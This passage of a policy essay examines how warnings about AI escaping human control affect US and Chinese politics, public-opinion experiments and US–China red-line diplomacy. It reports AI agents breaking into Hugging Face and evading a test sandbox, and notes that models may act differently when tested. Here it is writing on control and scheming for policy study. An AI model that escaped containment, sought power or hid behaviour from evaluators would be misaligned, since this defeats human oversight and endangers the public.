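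Johnson went further towards accepting the warning. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and in the same interview he called losing the lead over China a threat to national security. A loss-of-control warning is largely a claim that safety and keeping the lead conflict, and Johnson did not explain what he would do if they did.

The accord of 29 September suited this position well. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of its published terms requires a company to slow down. The following week Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In October the force told laboratories to report incidents, which Stan (2026), in *Super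 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes as rogue behaviour. Trump had previously said such things would not happen.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar take the warning nearly as far as Yudkowsky and Soares do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill they sponsor, proposes to forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

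The summary's definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would also include AGI. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted a press release whose definition covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. The difference matters because some of OpenAI's leaders were invoking AGI that same month when they described GPT-6 Astra.

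Sanders's office gave the Hugging Face break-in and the other escapes that summer as reasons for the bill. The sponsors were also concerned about misuse. Casar warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill would also prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. Casar's remedy for both dangers is that nobody, including the United States, should have superintelligence.

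Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. But it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass a pause and a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said it could not wait until 2027.

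Two replies do not fit the table. Representative Brad Sherman accepted the warning and wrote a bill on AI research and threat assessment in consultation with Soares. His office cites the title of Soares's book as a summary of the risk, but considers any future pause unlikely and complains that almost nobody is working on truly catastrophic dangers. Vice-President JD Vance described a different danger. In a speech at Samford University, he said that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves and bring extreme inequality, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in early December in *Вэнс*.

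### Reasons that officials give and reasons they may have

Public replies show which arguments officials think will persuade an audience. In September most Republican leaders answered the warnings by citing competition with China. Few voters want to lose to a rival, so the argument can persuade them whether or not the danger is real. The Truthdig commentary *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that once a government treats American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, it can call slowing down the dangerous choice.

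Trump also gave a commercial reason, more casually, which would remain even if China stopped developing AI. In November he said that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had also kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them before the elections. His speeches don't show whether China or the money matters more to him, and he may not separate them.

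Attacks on the people who warn are even less informative. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and others in Silicon Valley said that Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that Republicans consider hostile to the industry. Coxon denied it, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Even if the accusation were true, it would not show that Sacks thinks Coxon is wrong about AI.

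Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he wanted to allay the fears that industry leaders had raised. Common Dreams thought he did not know that the term already had a specific meaning. If he did not, the order is little evidence of what he thinks of the danger. If he wanted to calm people, he knew that the warnings were having an effect. Either way, people who want to ban superintelligence now have to explain that they do not mean all AI.

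The politicians who accepted the warning have motives too. Sanders has campaigned against the power of very rich men for decades, and a ban on what he calls the technology oligarchs' most ambitious project fits that campaign well. Jeffries was in opposition, so he could call for a slowdown without delivering one or taking the blame if China drew ahead. Both men may be sincere, but a Democrat who called for a pause in September 2026 gave up much less than a president would have.

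None of these officials publicly said that the United States should build superintelligence because it might escape control. Before the September warnings, Trump was already saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent gave China as his reason. The warnings do not appear to have given them a new wish for the technology, though they may have had reasons to keep such a wish private. The warnings also did little to restrain them. Outsiders can at least test Bessent's reason, since it depends on whether China would refuse to pause.

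## Survey experiments and simulation games on how warnings are received

Officials choose which reasons to give in public, and nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 without the warnings. Survey experiments let researchers test the effect of warnings on a small scale by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers.

### Four versions of an arms-race story

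An early experiment on AI and international rivalry comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans. All the respondents first read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing else. The other three each read a short news article:

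- The first article urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

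GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the survey report's chapter on this experiment, reports that most messages changed very little. The exception was the article quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China did not make people noticeably more eager to compete, possibly because everyone, including the group with no article, had already read that China was racing.

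The Hawking article also warned of war and had no clear effect, so the result for the Musk article may depend on the speaker, the wording or luck. The experiment could also have missed smaller effects. With about 500 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.18 standard deviations or more, by the usual rule of thumb. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

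Respondents on average weakly agreed with both statements. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation between the two answers of −0.06 in the group that read no article and −0.12 in the group that read the Musk article. A correlation of −1 would mean that people treated the policies as strict alternatives, so even readers of the Musk article, the most effective warning, saw little conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

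The articles warned of a war between countries, which would harm the winner too, and none said that AI might escape human control. The experiment therefore tests Karnofsky's caution frame better than it tests a loss-of-control warning.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested messages closer to a loss-of-control warning. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a fourth saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would not differ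 between groups.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. Whichever headlines people read, they worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

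Karnofsky predicted that people who hear that AI is dangerous will conclude that it is powerful, and the experiments provide weak evidence of this. In the first, the catastrophe headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause ordinary harms by 0.18 points. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and was not significant after the correction. Participants in the second experiment answered a direct question about how powerful they thought AI was. The article focuses on other outcomes, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether the catastrophe headlines affected their answers.

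People can believe that AI is powerful without wanting their country to build it first, and none of the three outcomes the article analyses measures whether they want that. The experiments also did not include the kind of misuse warning that might interest a defence ministry. The headlines about present harms covered harmful uses such as misinformation, and states already know about propaganda.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, comes closer to the question of what people want their governments to have. Its researchers expected people who saw AI as riskier to be less supportive of military AI, and found the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people who call AI risky may simply mean that it matters a great deal, which would be a small-scale example of the prize reading. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people might hold both opinions because they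 see the world as dangerous. The researchers suggest that future work test directly whether cues about strategic rivalry turn worries about military AI into support for it.

Advocates have tested messages too, usually to find out what moves people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Several of them work for organisations that run campaigns, which gives them practical experience but also an interest in the answer. If they are right, extinction warnings have little effect on most voters in either direction, though a small number of officials could still react strongly.

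### Banning superintelligence and beating China

Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the pollster was campaigning for the policy. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the result. But that poll, from May 2023, found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which doesn't show that they supported a ban.

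An earlier poll also found broad agreement with a warning. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed when a student organization asked them in 2024. The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no trade-offs.

Support for competing is just as broad when the question names China. In spring 2025, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated its importance 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about China leading 6 or higher.

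If both polls are roughly right, at least 36% of Americans want a halt to superintelligence until it is safe and also want their country to lead in AI. The figure is rough because the polls asked different people at different times. The two wishes are compatible, since a country can lead in useful AI without building superintelligence. But a president could cite either poll as public support for his policy.

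RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it more important, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that people support American leadership largely because of the technology's opportunities, and that their worry about Chinese leadership comes from their general feelings about China. If so, Americans who want their country to lead are responding more to products like ChatGPT than to warnings about AI.

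In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The difference between 72% and 43% could come entirely from the answer options.

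None of these polls included the question on which Bessent's argument depends, whether the United States should hold back even if China does not. In the Roussel model, holding back alone takes far more fear of losing control than a joint pause does. Some of the 64% presumably imagined a halt for everybody, so the figure does not show how many would support a halt by the United States alone.

### Officials' own estimates of the risk

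Voters do not decide on weapons programmes, so the views of people who advise on them matter more. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked or still worked for the government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the project, called the AI Risk Barometer, with support from the Future of Life Institute.

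When asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72% of the practitioners included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, more than any other threat. People gradually ceding decisions to AI was included by 39%. But when they were asked about risks from the military's own use of AI, their top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. An adversary's AI eroding American superiority came third.

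They also took loss of control seriously. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

The survey's next question was how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 14% set it between 5% and 20%, and 12% set it at 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to name a limit. So at most about a quarter of these practitioners would accept the 15% risk that a racing state takes in the Roussel model.

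Most of their stated limits are stricter than the double-digit risk that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects officials to tolerate. But a strict limit is easy to set in a survey, where no rival is about to overtake anyone. Officials can also apparently believe that the risk is too high and still not want to slow down much. Among the 56 people who gave both a risk estimate and a limit, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above their limit. Yet in the whole sample only 12% wanted to give safety strong priority over speed, while 38% wanted a balance and 29% leaned towards speed.

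Only 10% of respondents would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind of system that a race to superintelligence would produce. Several criticised a new Manhattan Project, mainly because it would make the government more dependent on a few companies. Most (61%) supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, though respondents rated international coordination the least effective way of preventing catastrophe.

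Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so their sample probably overrepresents people who already cared about AI risk. They did not test different messages on different respondents, and they describe opinions without trying to explain them. A useful first step would be to compare the policies chosen by respondents who ranked misuse first with those chosen by respondents who worried more about loss of control.

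In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says that the summer's loss-of-control incidents happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the results. But the Hugging Face break-in happened a few days before the survey closed, and the public learned of it only the day after it closed. A second round of the survey could show whether an actual incident changes officials' minds more than a warning does.

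### Playing at being a government

Simulation games, unlike surveys, let players respond to one another over several turns. Intelligence Rising began as a loosely structured role-play, and in September 2019 its designers turned it into a tabletop game at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Players represent governments and AI companies as the technology advances.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects the reflections of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. In their experience, races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain. So some players did try to slow down, and their difficulty resembled the Trust situation in the Roussel model.

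When players build an advanced AI, the facilitator determines how safe it turns out to be. Players can hardly dismiss the warning as science fiction, because the facilitator can make it come true. The game therefore shows how people behave once they accept that control may fail, but not whether they would accept it in the first place, which is the point at which many officials stop listening.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Facilitators differed slightly in how they resolved questions such as safety, and their recollections are less reliable than a count of every decision. People who sign up for a game about the future of AI are probably more interested in AI's risks than the average minister. Above all, players don't have to live with the results of losing control of a superintelligence, or face an election after letting China win.

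Facilitators could turn the game into an experiment by giving some tables a briefing about a hostile state and others a briefing about uncontrollable AI. But players at one table influence each other, so each game counts as a single result. Even with 43 games split between the two briefings, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference between their effects.

### An experiment that would compare the two warnings

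None of these studies gives one group a misuse warning and another a loss-of-control warning, then compares their views on racing. A survey experiment could do this at reasonable cost. Each group would read an article about the same AI system, one able to do the work of the best scientists and hackers. The articles that describe a disaster would give the same death toll and quote the same expert, and would differ only in the cause of the disaster.

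| Group | What goes wrong in the article | Expected effect on wanting to build the system first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Nothing | Baseline |
| Terrorists | A terrorist group uses the system to kill | Little, with more support for restrictions |
| Hostile state | A rival government uses it to kill | A rise |
| Careless rival | It escapes a rival government that cut corners | A rise, if readers think their own country more careful |
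| Any builder | It escapes, and would have escaped the most careful builder | None, or a fall |

The expectations in the last column follow from the argument that the kind of danger determines whether a warning encourages a race. The fourth group tests Tan's saviour premium. A sixth group would read nothing, and comparing it with the first would show the effect of the claim of great power alone. If the last article raised support for building as much as the description of the system alone did, Karnofsky's worry would apply to loss-of-control warnings too.

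People would then rate several policies separately, including building the system first, buying access to it, restricting who may use it, and banning it. The ban question should have two versions, one in which China joins and one in which it refuses. Some of the wording already exists in earlier surveys. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether respondents' country should work with others on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. Asking this second question before people read the article would show whether the warnings work differently on those who put their own country first.

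The experiment should also measure the beliefs that the race models take as given. Respondents could estimate how much the winner would gain, how bad an escape would be, and how likely their own country would be to keep control. A week later, researchers could ask them what the article had been about, to see whether they remembered only the part about power, as Karnofsky's friend did.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Six groups would need 9,600 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

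Officials are harder to study. The Institute for Security and Technology took eleven weeks to recruit 111 practitioners, paying them $150 each, and comparing two groups of 55 would reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Researchers could more efficiently give each official several fictional briefings in random order and ask for a budget after each one. The institute had its respondents divide 100 points among areas of technology, and officials could divide their budgets the same way among building, restriction, safety research and negotiation. However, they would soon guess what the researchers were comparing.

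A Chinese version would matter as much as an American one, since a warning that restrains only one state may change neither state's choice. In 2019 Zhang and Dafoe planned to ask Chinese respondents about cooperation with the United States. Their American respondents had, on average, rated cooperation most likely on making AI's aims match human values (48%) and least likely on preventing AI surveillance (40%).

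## Red lines on loss of control in US–China talks

Since 2023, Chinese and American scientists have tried the kind of cooperation Zhang and Dafoe asked about, meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to seek agreement on limits for AI. Officials have followed more slowly and in vaguer terms. Both sets of talks bear on whether rivals can share a fear of losing control more easily than they can give up a weapon.

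### Five meetings of scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin called the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in October 2023. Yao and Zhang teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants warned that uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity.

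The scientists met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed a list of red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show. Twenty-four people signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. They included former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

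In Venice that September, the scientists wanted every developer to show its own government that its systems would not cross such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests penalizing countries that do not enforce the rules by making access to other countries' markets depend on compliance.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt almost entirely with loss of control. The signatories of its statement wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to help verify them. They met Chinese officials and company executives again.

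In London in April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists turned to misuse, and warned that terrorists and lone individuals would soon have hacking abilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only at the end of its summary, among the broader risks to come. The meeting shows that these scientists can discuss dangers other than loss of control together.

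### What the Beijing list forbids

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) describes risks from "misuse and loss of control" and gives a non-exhaustive list of five limits covering both.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Kind of danger | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Loss of control | Some speed in AI research |
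| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | Loss of control | Nothing it wants |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons treaties | Misuse | Help with nuclear warheads |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Either | Attacks that run without people |
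| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Loss of control | Nothing it wants |

The red line on cyberattacks is the hardest to classify as misuse or loss of control. An AI system that attacks a bank on its own initiative is out of control, but the bank might not be able to tell this from an attack that a criminal started with one instruction. The wording forbids both, but it does not forbid a military hacker from using AI to find a flaw and then breaking in himself, which is roughly what the NSA reportedly wanted Mythos Preview for.

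### Whether a danger to the builder is easier to share

Rivals will probably agree more readily on preventing loss of control than on giving up weapons. A government that wants to keep control of its own AI wants this whatever its rival does, so it can promise to try without trusting the rival as much. But if it gives up a useful weapon, it loses badly when the rival cheats, and it can detect cheating only by looking into the rival's military secrets.

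A government also has some interest in its rival keeping control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and co-authors, argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The paper proposes that governments likewise publish solutions to the control problem.

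The comparison works up to a point. A lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive, but a method of controlling superintelligence would let a government use a system that nobody now dares to build. An American official who fears Chinese dominance might prefer China to remain unsure that it could control superintelligence, so long as that kept it from building the system at all. Sharing the method would ease fears of losing control but increase fears of Chinese dominance.

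The Beijing list partly supports the idea that states can more easily agree on dangers to the builder. Three of its five lines concern loss of control, and no government wants its own AI systems to seek power or deceive it. But the scientists also agreed on lines about weapons and cyberattacks, so they evidently did not find misuse too divisive to mention. They mostly avoided limits that would deprive a state of a weapon it values. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, and the cyberattack line does not restrict a state's human hackers.

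Nuclear weapons are an exception because the list, read literally, would stop an American or Chinese laboratory from using AI to design a better warhead. Neither government has adopted that rule.

The London declaration avoids the same difficulty more openly. Its signatories asked the United States and China in particular to work together against AI-aided attacks, but only those by "non-state actors". A footnote in the English text defines these as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese text, printed above the English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), defines them as people acting without a government's authorisation. Under either definition, the declaration does not cover a state's own hackers.

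Rival states can agree about terrorists misusing AI and about losing control of AI, because both threaten every government. They leave out misuse by a rival state, though warnings about it are the misuse warnings most likely to start a race. So the division into misuse and loss of control does not quite predict what rivals can agree on.

Some limits meant to prevent loss of control could also hold a state back. An AI that improves itself might be the quickest way to get ahead, and requiring human approval would slow it down. A government that thought its engineers careful would see this delay as a disadvantage, and a larger one the more often people had to approve a step. The signatories did not say how often approval is needed, so one signature at the start of a year of automated research might satisfy their wording.

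### How Chinese officials write about losing control

China's regulators began to describe loss of control in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

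Replication and power seeking are on the scientists' list, which they had handed to officials in person. The scientists may well have influenced the drafters, but the overlap is weak evidence that they did, because China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration and the same fears were common among AI researchers everywhere.

A longer version followed in September 2025. It added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly and unexpectedly before it seeks power, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. By then the subject had reached the top of the party, or near it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly that July that AI which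 repeatedly improves itself could escape control.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A contributor to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese policy, calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that China's leaders necessarily mean what AI safety researchers mean. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal used a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power. On that definition, people also lose some control when they accept whatever an obedient chatbot tells them.

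Chinese rules also use the phrase in an ordinary engineering sense. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside software flaws and data tampering. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users must keep the final say over its decisions. The European code of practice uses the term in the same sense, and a government can take this risk seriously without believing in superintelligence.

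China has its own reasons to like international rules. Xi said at the same conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), and he offered poorer countries help through open-source models. A state that is behind in a technology usually gains from rules it helps write. Warnings about losing human control let Chinese diplomats look more responsible than Washington without giving up much. But when Amodei asked for a slowdown, which would have restrained those in the lead most, Chinese state newspapers attacked him.

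Open releases are also hard to reconcile with the fear of losing control, because a developer cannot recall published weights and anybody can remove the safeguards. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, so China has incidents of its own to worry about. The scientists in London asked for tests before release partly because a company cannot reverse an open release.

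### From nuclear launch to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed a first red line, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both leaders kept all their warheads and gave up only the option of letting a machine launch one, which few presidents want. Rendall and his co-authors note that this option might tempt a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground, and that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as the dead hand. The pledge does address a danger to the state that builds such a system, because a launch on a false alarm would bring retaliation, but it does not concern superintelligence.

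In September 2025 campaigners took the scientists' idea to the United Nations. During the General Assembly's opening week, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for red lines. In it, more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. According to The Verge Today, the organisers were two non-profit groups, CeSIA and the Future Society, and a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. The campaign's website, AI Red Lines, quotes supporters including Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

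At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi then set up a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing's statement called them the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters less than it seems, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

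The November exchange may have consisted only of the leaders' meeting. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that work on the dialogue had begun and that the next summit would advance it. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press accounts of that week describe no separate session of experts, and nobody has published a list of tests compared or incidents reported.

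The Shenzhen talks produced a statement about armed force. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using his government's abbreviation for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes narrower versions from the same interview, covering only "major military actions" or the launch of a major operation. It is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as major, and a general can be involved in a decision without being able to stop it.

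The published accounts do not match very well. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's version, which is narrower. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, which may be the same commitment under a grander name. It adds that Trump said the two men had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

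If Bessent's account is right, the understanding expanded in two years from covering nuclear weapons to covering major military action generally. Biden, Trump and Xi have agreed that people should stay in charge of weapons, but they have not publicly agreed to limit any weapon or to forbid AI that improves itself.

The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that America would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

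### What the sceptics get right

Scientists cannot bind states, and the organisers of the dialogues never claimed they could. Signatures from people such as Fu Ying and Zhipu's chief executive carry more weight than a professor's, because the Chinese government listens to Fu and the chief executive decides what Zhipu builds. But nobody is responsible for deciding whether a system has crossed a red line. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one could argue that they had crossed the line on cyberattacks, or that the financial loss was not serious enough, but neither conclusion would have had any consequences.

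Verification is a deeper problem, because the red lines concern what a model is able or inclined to do, and an inspector can only find that out by testing it. Rendall and his co-authors note that advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently because of it. A system that crossed the line on deception could therefore hide that it had crossed the others. The Shanghai signatories were already describing milder versions of this behaviour sixteen months after the Beijing meeting.

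Governments could monitor large data centres instead of models if they accepted inspectors. Proponents of deterrence by sabotage point out that a rival that can see a data centre can also threaten it. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that monitoring hardware would work forever, because better algorithms should eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available machines.

The incident channel is easier to make work, since the governments only have to contact each other. But a government would have to admit a failure to its main rival, perhaps while its own engineers were still trying to understand it. OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents were behind the July attack. A warning that arrived a week late would be less useful, though it might still keep the other side from blaming an enemy.

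Chinese companies' ambitions are the strongest evidence against the view that China is holding back on AI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was now certain but only a beginning, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

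The Beijing list would allow Wu's final stage only with human approval and assistance. IDAIS lists no one from Alibaba among the signatories for its first four meetings. Wu was also speaking to customers and investors at an event for selling cloud services, and 380 billion yuan over three years is modest compared with what the largest American companies spend in one year. His speech is good evidence that a Chinese company can announce a plan for superintelligence without the government objecting in public, but it does little to show that the government has such a plan.

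### Whether China is racing

Rendall and his co-authors give two reasons for judging that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not, "at any rate in public", talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who signed the scientists' Shanghai statement, for the view that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. They also cite some evidence against their judgement, an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence.

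Their judgement fits the evidence from open sources. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, which would be odd if China were racing in secret. Bessent himself said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy, and that its own chip industry was probably many years behind. But a government short of chips would look restrained whether or not it wanted to be, and published papers would not reveal a military project. The three writers also argue against racing, which gives them a reason to favour this conclusion.

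The diplomatic record tells us less than one might hope. An official text shows that a government was willing to endorse certain words, which its critics can later quote back. It is evidence of intention only to the extent that keeping the promise requires some sacrifice or outsiders can check compliance, and the pledges on human control require little sacrifice and are hard to check. The Soviet Union signed a far more specific promise about germ weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme.

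Chinese officials have now written about AI escaping control in two frameworks and a set of guidelines, and Xi has talked about human control to an international audience and to Trump. Washington did not pressure them to do this. If Beijing regarded the danger as an American trick, it would probably have left it out, just as it rejected Amodei's request to slow down. Officials in Beijing seem to accept that AI could escape control, but to deny that this obliges China to slow down.

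American officials hold a similar position about China. Bessent says America cannot pause because China will not, but nobody has reported Trump or Xi asking the other to pause at any of their three meetings in 2026. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
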